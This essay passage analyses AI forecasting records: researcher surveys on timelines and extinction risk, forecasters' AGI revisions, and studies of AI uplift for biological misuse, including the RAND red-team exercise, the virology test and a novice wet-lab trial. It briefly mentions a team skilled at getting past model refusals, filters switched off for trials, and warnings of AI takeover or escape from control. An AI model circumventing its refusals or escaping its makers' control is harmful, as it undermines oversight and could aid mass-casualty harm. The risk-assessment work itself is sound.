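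The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different index, not measured by METR, and it describes the best model available anywhere, while the company figures describe OpenAI's and Google's own models. When Naam matched each company's models with their own index scores, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Critics also replied that employees may give AI some impossible tasks, and that Anthropic, which has published less detail, may be further ahead. These objections don't seem enough to explain a more than thirtyfold gap.

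Naam also found that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. This matters for judging danger because building a weapon, or a model escaping its makers' control, would involve messy problems with no automatic check on each step. A forecaster could therefore have predicted every benchmark score since GPT-4 correctly and still expected dangerous abilities too soon.

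## Tracing how timelines and risk estimates moved after each jump

The warnings of 2023 depended on two things that benchmark scores do not measure: when AI will match people at everything, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it does. People often run the two together, as if a nearer date were itself a higher risk, but the relation is

R(T) = F(T) × q

where F(T) is the probability that someone builds human-level AI by year T, q is the probability that such AI then causes a catastrophe, and R(T) is the chance of a catastrophe from AI built by that year. If F(T) rises while q stays the same, the danger comes sooner but is no greater in the long run. A new model might be a good reason to change one of these numbers, both or neither.

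### Thirteen years closer in one year

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues, with almost the same questions each time. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

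*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports when surveyed AI researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the October 2023 survey. The date moved by only one year between the first two surveys, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appeared in that period. Before the third, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and Google and Anthropic launched competitors. The survey can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of ChatGPT, or from a year of news coverage about both.

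The sample had changed too. AI Impacts contacted authors from two venues in 2022 and received 738 responses, then contacted authors from six venues in 2023 and received 2,778. Grace and colleagues found that the wider choice of venues had no notable effect on opinion, so most of the thirteen-year shift probably reflects a real change in opinion.

Other answers moved much less. The date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of such machines moved from 2029 to 2027. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected dates for these came forward by just one year, and 11 moved later. Many of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the difference is still striking. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI progress much more than their expectations for particular tasks.

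AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, three months after the first version of o1, and published it in September 2026. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that expectations moved earlier again. An exception was the forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 the researchers expected this in 27 years, or about 2050, while the median Todd quotes from the 2024 survey was around 2054. The two figures may come from slightly different calculations, but there is no sign that o1's skill at school mathematics had made researchers expect a famous proof sooner.

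AI solved a Millennium problem less than two years later, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November 2026. A typical researcher who had seen o1 was therefore wrong by almost three decades about the first of these, though the median is the middle of a wide range of answers and some respondents will have been much closer. Experts on the LEAP panel were also divided on a similar question in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

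### The extinction estimate stayed where it was

The same surveys ask about the probability that advanced AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of this question, each with different conditions. All respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as extinction. The median was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

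*FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, says that the median has been at least 5% in every survey and that the estimate for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2016 as in 2023. The expected date of human-level AI moved thirteen years closer, but the typical researcher's estimate of the risk hardly changed. If GPT-4 or the open letters of spring 2023 had frightened the field as a whole, that estimate should have risen.

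However, a fair number of people could have become more worried without moving the median from 5%. People like round numbers, and so many respondents chose 5% that the answer at the 45th percentile was also 5%. The safer conclusion is that there was no large, general rise in alarm.

The stable median is also compatible with greater danger in the near future. Suppose 5% is the chance of disaster once AI can do every task. In 2022 researchers gave such AI a 50% chance by 2060, which made the chance of a disaster from AI built by then

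0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025

or 2.5%. In 2023 the same 2.5% applied to AI built by 2047. Nobody had to become more pessimistic about AI for the risk to come thirteen years closer, and that is a reason to start work on safeguards earlier.

About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, so worried people could easily have been overrepresented, as critics have suspected. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. The most persuasive evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of AI smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were campaigning about extinction.

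These answers show that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers, which is some evidence against treating it as a fringe view. They are much weaker evidence that 5% is the right number. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are not forecasting experts, and Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

Opinion about what to do may have changed more. In 2023, respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone can come to favour slowing down because AI seems closer, while still thinking catastrophe is unlikely.

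### How a question can move the date by decades

The headline result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047, the year by which machines were forecast to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the answer was 2116. That was earlier than the 2164 forecast from the previous year's survey, but still almost seventy years after the date for every task. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. Perhaps people picture physical work when they read "occupation", or perhaps thinking about truck drivers and surgeons first makes full automation seem harder.

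A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that machines could do every task to reach 50%, and their answers put that date 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the date 34 years away. AI Impacts combined the two results with equal weight. The difference in wording can't explain the change since 2022, because the 2022 survey also used both formats. Even the later of the two dates was closer than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

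Someone then has to combine hundreds of conflicting opinions into one curve, and AI Impacts does this by averaging the probabilities for each year. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 0%, 2% and 70%, their average is 24%, but their median is 2%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the questions about tasks and occupations, used medians instead of averages, and got a 50% date of 2073 from the same 2023 responses. Adamczewski had very low confidence that medians were the better choice, and thought it more important to show how widely the experts disagreed. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. Many respondents may not have realised this, since 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date.

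None of these dates is reliable enough to plan around by itself. The change between surveys is more informative, because the same wording and arithmetic presumably bias the answers in the same direction each time. But the size of the change depends on the question. The forecast date for full automation moved thirteen years earlier when people were asked about tasks and forty-eight years earlier when they were asked about occupations.

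### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP avoids the problem of changing samples. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, its panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the journalist Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89.

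The superforecasters started lower and moved further, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. This fits the earlier finding that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had. These are averages, though, and participants disagreed a good deal, with 15% raising their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

Silver's scale measures good and bad effects alike, so a higher level does not imply greater danger. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and almost 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

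The panel's date for AGI needs careful reading. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050. But this was the expected date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives

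0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put a 75% chance on 2065 under the same condition, so their overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

Panellists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had earlier misdescribed the answers to a similar question. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that AI was following a "rapid" scenario in 2030, and the institute presented their average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after a reader noticed the problem. If everyone were sure that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of their colleagues to misjudge it, the average answer would be 23%, but the probability they gave the rapid scenario would be close to zero.

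Leaders in AI safety expect human-level AI much earlier. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the economy. That is 17 years earlier than LEAP's date, even though this definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it includes physical jobs. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

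A survey of AI safety leaders will find more worry than a survey of AI researchers, since few people spend their careers on a danger they consider remote, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The correlation between the leaders' dates for human-level AI and their risk estimates was −0.25, meaning that people with earlier dates tended to see slightly more risk. Squaring that correlation shows that differences over timing account for roughly 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Most of their disagreement was about what happens after human-level AI arrives, which a faster trend in benchmark scores can't settle.

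### Forecasts that moved both ways

Surveys rarely record why people change their minds, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have documented their own changes much more fully. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates below are based on the 18-month shift reported in a later update, and some of the oldest entries used looser definitions of AGI.

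| Date of forecast | What had recently happened | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 released the year before | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | Better scores on MATH and MMLU than forecast | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT released | 2027 | No new figure |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 released the previous year | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | o1 released, o3 announced | 2027 | 2032 |
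| April 2025 | *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | New forecasting model | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others tested | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo changed his forecast most in 2020, from about 2050 at the start of the year to a 50% chance that humanity would pass the "point of no return" by 2030. GPT-3 came out between those two forecasts. GPT-4's release in March 2023 did not change his date, which he had settled on in December 2022 as 2027. He may have known about the model by then, because he had worked at OpenAI, which finished training it in August 2022. Either way, someone who already expected AGI in 2027 had no reason to be shocked by GPT-4.

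In July 2022, Lifland wrote of having "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and moved their forecast from 2060 to 2050. Lifland's next recorded forecast, made after GPT-4, was 2038. Lifland thinks GPT-4 was probably part of the reason for the change.

The two forecasters changed their timelines in opposite directions after the reasoning models came out. In December 2024 Lifland shortened his by three years, partly because AI was scoring better on research tasks than expected. In February 2025 Kokotajlo lengthened his by a year, mainly because of an argument that AI would have to close several gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the work of a programmer. He also suspected that a slowdown in gains from training larger models had influenced him.

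Both became more cautious over the rest of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but newspapers reported this as a retreat from a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had used 2027 as the most likely year, not the median, and they have since added a note to say so. The scenario's title encouraged the mistake, and several articles compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

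The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the forecasts, moving Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for such automation from three years to one. Other people can check the measurements behind the faster doubling, but the lower requirement, which also brought his date forward, was a personal judgement.

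By August they had a simpler method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, and assumed that the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. If the present speed-up is s₁, full automation corresponds to s₂, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

d × log₂((s₂ − 1) / (s₁ − 1))

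Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. But he thought the present speed-up might be as low as 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, which would give over 44 months and a date in the spring of 2030. Nobody knows the present speed-up well enough to choose between those dates.

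Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, based on this speed-up, time horizons and company revenue. This agreement was seen as encouraging, but he had guessed the inputs for all three, so the methods were less independent than they look. Lifland's range remained very wide, with a 10% chance of full coding automation by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

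In November, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic by forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Each put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Lifland's median forecast for automating coding alone, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

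### Whether the revisions were reasonable

A forecaster who has accounted for all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. A forecaster who expects to shorten their timeline next year should shorten it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, although a run of surprising news could also produce one.

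By this standard the surveyed researchers were slow. Their date for AI that could do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. GPT-4 was roughly on the earlier trend, so it did not justify such a large change for anyone already following that trend. Most of the change looks like an overdue correction after ChatGPT and GPT-4 made years of progress hard to ignore. Whether 2047 is the better date is still unknown, but the evidence supported an earlier date, and the even larger error on mathematics suggests that researchers did not move theirs far enough.

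Hinton's change of mind looks less eccentric in this light. His estimated date for smarter-than-human AI moved further than the typical researcher's, but in the same direction and for much the same reason. Lifland's dates moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which also looks like underreaction. Kokotajlo anticipated the jumps better than either. His median changed little when GPT-4 arrived, and since 2025 it has moved later and then earlier again. A good forecast would move this way, but so would a lucky first guess, and it is too early to tell which his was because AGI has not arrived.

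The revisions of November 2026 are harder to judge. When an acceleration that was so unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model seems to happen, forecasters should doubt the model and change it substantially, but they should also doubt the observation. If the pace were only 1.3 times the historical one, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be far less surprising and would call for a much smaller revision. The direction of the change was sensible, but moving Lifland's forecast more than two years earlier seems too much, given that the change was based mainly on one estimate and most of the underlying evidence was redacted.

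Estimates of near-term danger have risen with these dates. In 2023 Christiano's figures implied only about a 3% chance that AI built before 2030 would take over. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that two months later he was warning of a possible takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause, and it also covers the objections of many sceptics. Because "meaningful" is not a number, we cannot tell whether Christiano now thinks a takeover is more likely overall or only expects the dangerous period to begin sooner. If he had raised his chance of such AI arriving by 2030 from 15% to 60% and changed nothing else, the 3% would have become 13%, even though his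 view of how dangerous such AI is had stayed the same.

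## Testing a danger forecast from start to finish, using biology

Most warnings about AI omit at least one of the following: the dangerous ability, when it would arrive, or how much risk it would add. A group of experts supplied all three for biological misuse by estimating when AI would match a top team of virologists on a particular test, and how much more likely a deadly epidemic would be if it did. AI matched the team at least five years earlier than most of the experts expected. Other researchers have since measured how much practical help such models give.

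For a model's high test score to lead to an epidemic, someone has to get useful advice from the model and then carry it out in a laboratory. That person must also want to kill on a huge scale, obtain the materials, escape detection and release something that spreads. Researchers know a fair amount about the early steps but very little about the later ones.

### What the models of GPT-4's day added

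In summer 2023 RAND had teams of researchers play malicious groups and write plans for a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the main experiment, which had 12 teams of three people and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team used the internet alone and two teams used the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

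Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four of them for biology and four for operations. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so that a good result in one area could not hide a hopeless one in the other. One team with AI scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave

√(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37

The teams without AI averaged 3.52 and the teams with it averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

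Twelve teams are too few to detect a modest benefit, especially when the teams differ so much. RAND ran three extra teams in one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15, although both teams had a model. The third was skilled at getting round a model's refusals and scored highest, at 5.24, but according to its chat logs, it succeeded mainly by reading academic papers. The specialists also used a more lenient process to score that plan. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Refusals also affected the results, since one of the two models declined so many questions that its users went back to searching the web.

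According to Walsh (2024), RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The experiment does not support a claim that broad. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, so a reader could not tell whether the next generation would be safe.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. With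 GPT-4, accuracy scores averaged 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI noted that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which may explain why they gained more than the students. Their larger gain therefore does not prove that AI helps experts more. Both groups used GPT-4 without a web browser or other tools and had only five hours, although nearly everyone finished in time.

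These studies, like OpenAI's red teaming before GPT-4's release, gave no sign that the models could take an unskilled person most of the way to making a weapon. They are much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Both studies assessed written answers, so neither shows how anyone would have done in a laboratory.

### A virology test and the forecast attached to it

Results on biology benchmarks were more alarming by early 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a person or a model can troubleshoot difficult laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own field.

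The experts' low average is partly a result of the format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements and asks for all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

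p⁵

A score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and a score of 43.8% to about 85%. Real judgements are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that o3 was clearly better than a typical expert at such questions without knowing twice as much virology.

Before anyone had compared AI with teams of virologists on this test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 top generalist forecasters, what various AI abilities would do to the risk of an epidemic. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

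| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. The experts' own numbers suggest how surprising this was. The risk question assumed that AI would match the team by early 2026. Since the overall estimate of 0.3% has to include that possibility, its probability could be at most

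0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2

or 20%, and that maximum assumes there would be no risk at all if AI did not match the team. Medians from a group need not fit together exactly, but the result is consistent with the late dates that participants gave.

There are good reasons to doubt that the experts now think the yearly risk is 1.5%. The table gives that risk for an excellent test score, but only 1.25% for AI that enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The second ability would be far more dangerous, because it includes success in the laboratory. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that AI was improving quickly in many other ways. More likely, they had no precise idea how a test score translates into deaths, and the difference between the two figures means little.

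A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates as the table implies they would. Later in 2025, when o3 had already matched the top team, the institute asked another panel about a similar event in 2028. This time it also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, which should make the estimate slightly higher. The median was again 0.3%, without the predicted fivefold increase. The panels may have differed, and the second may have factored in the safeguards that companies were adding by then. Still, the original 1.5% should carry less weight if a similar panel saw no such rise in risk after AI had passed the test.

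Nobody can score the risk estimate itself yet. Even if 2028 passed without such an epidemic, that would reveal little, since the chance of that outcome is 99.7% on the lower estimate and 98.5% on the higher one. It is easier to test the assumption that good advice about virology enables people to do virology.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested that assumption in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These included o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The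 developers' filters for dangerous biology requests were switched off for the trial.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave everyone safety instruction and four hours of training in using AI, but did not show them how to do the experiments. Participants had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and make the method work. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI.

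Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, so the trial had much less statistical power than they intended. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

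Results on individual tasks were more favourable to the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), producing the virus (18% against 12%) and two supporting tasks, but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

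Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had registered in advance. Still, it fits the pattern of small advantages across most of the work. AI probably helped somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have turned most novices into competent virologists.

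The trial is more informative about large absolute gains than its low statistical power suggests. The difference in the main result was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% range of about −10 to +7, which excludes an increase of 10 points. The result is compatible with AI doubling a success rate of 6.6%, but it can still be reassuring because most people would fail even at the doubled rate.

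The result is reassuring only about people like these participants, working under these conditions. Half of the participants were studying or had studied biology-related subjects, so the group was not typical of the public. Participants also received the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The tasks were separate exercises, and making a dangerous virus would be harder than making this harmless one. But a determined attacker could work for much longer than 156 hours, and might have helpers or more experience of using AI.

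OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High rating in biology while this trial was running. The trial's result somewhat supports the AI Digest respondents who had thought such a rating unlikely, but OpenAI had to decide before anyone knew the result.

That timing problem will recur. According to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and cost $1.9 million. Developers used to use poor benchmark scores to rule out danger quickly, but this no longer works once models outscore experts. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model.

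### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

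| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, virologists were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the two. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, though the order held in most of the institute's checks.

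Virologists went wrong mainly because they overestimated how many beginners could do the work without AI. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, or been thinking of students with a teacher. They expected the smallest relative effect from AI in the table, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The two figures measure slightly different things, and dividing one median by another is crude. Even so, the virologists' poor overall accuracy doesn't show that they exaggerated the power of AI.

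The forecasting record in biology therefore contains two opposite errors. Experts expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top virology team on a test, but it did so in 2025 because the test was easier for AI than they thought. Forecasters then expected models of that strength to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but the models did not, because laboratory work was harder for people than the forecasters thought. The first error alone would make the experts look complacent, and the second alone would make them look alarmist.

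Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest revision seems right after one trial of models that were already being replaced.

The forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI, against 5% without it. This conditional forecast is more useful than the one based on the virology test, because it depends on what people manage to do. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecasts of the AI group's success rate were 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These forecasts imply very slow improvement for a technology whose test scores have mostly risen faster than forecasters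 expected, and they may be an overreaction to a single disappointing result.

### Why the same models did so much better on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who published in the same month as Hong and colleagues, also studied novices but found a far larger effect. They gave people eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks either with AI or without it. People were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, people with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

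The two studies used largely the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and differed mainly in what people had to do. In the computer study, a model could often produce the answer itself, and the novice only had to recognise it and pass it on. Novices did not always manage this, since the models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge. The computer study is strong evidence that AI can give an untrained person expert-level answers, but it provides little evidence that the person can use them.

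Some weaknesses in the study may have inflated the effect. It had few participants, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and some people found online the questions for two of the benchmarks. The experts' time limit of 15 to 30 minutes per question may also have made the novices look better by comparison. None of this seems likely to explain a fourfold difference, so the contrast with the laboratory is probably real.

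That contrast has several plausible explanations, with different implications for the future. One is that practical biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique helped more than reading about it. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better AI answers alone will not remove it.

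In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case shows that a motivated amateur can sometimes learn difficult laboratory work without a teacher. But it involves chemistry rather than biology, and it can't show how often amateurs succeed, because a successful attacker attracts far more attention than people who tried and failed.

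Active Site's results give Brent and McKelvey some support. The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because it normally requires mentoring, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without AI. Assembling DNA was much harder, and bad advice was often the problem. The models frequently told participants to use the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals. These mistakes are made at the computer, before lab work begins, and later models or specialised software could correct them.

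Two findings weaken the case for assuming that the result from mid-2025 still applies to current models. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made one method of assembling DNA 79 times as efficient. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could begin to use specialised biology software, which might lower the expertise needed to work with it. The efficiency gain does not make a novice 79 times as likely to succeed, and starting to use the software does not show that an agent can design something with it.

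Participants may also have used AI badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so using it more was apparently not enough on its own. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group grew more confident that it would have helped them. The internet group was guessing, and much of the public argument about these models relies on similar guesses.

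The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI helps experts. They can spot wrong answers, ask better questions and carry out what a model suggests, so they may gain dangerous abilities before novices do. In written tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, although even their best plans were not fully workable. A review that year found no trial that measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. Active Site's result therefore cannot rule out that models already give substantial help to a smaller and more capable group of people.

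### From a capable person to an epidemic

Suppose that AI did make many more people able to produce a dangerous virus. The risk would still depend on how many of them would try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group would engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. In simplified form, the calculation for each group of people is

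P = A × L × S × R × E

where A is the number of people in the group, L the share who could make such a virus, S the share who would not be caught or stopped, R the chance that a capable person tries in a given year, and E the chance that an attempt spreads into an epidemic. Righetti applied this to biologists with doctorates, people with science or technical degrees, and other people, then added the results.

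For people with science or technical degrees, Righetti assumed that A was about 20 million and that 1% could make a virus without AI. That gives 200,000 capable people. If each had a 0.03 in a million chance of trying in a given year, the expected number of attempts would be

200,000 × 0.03 / 1,000,000 = 0.006

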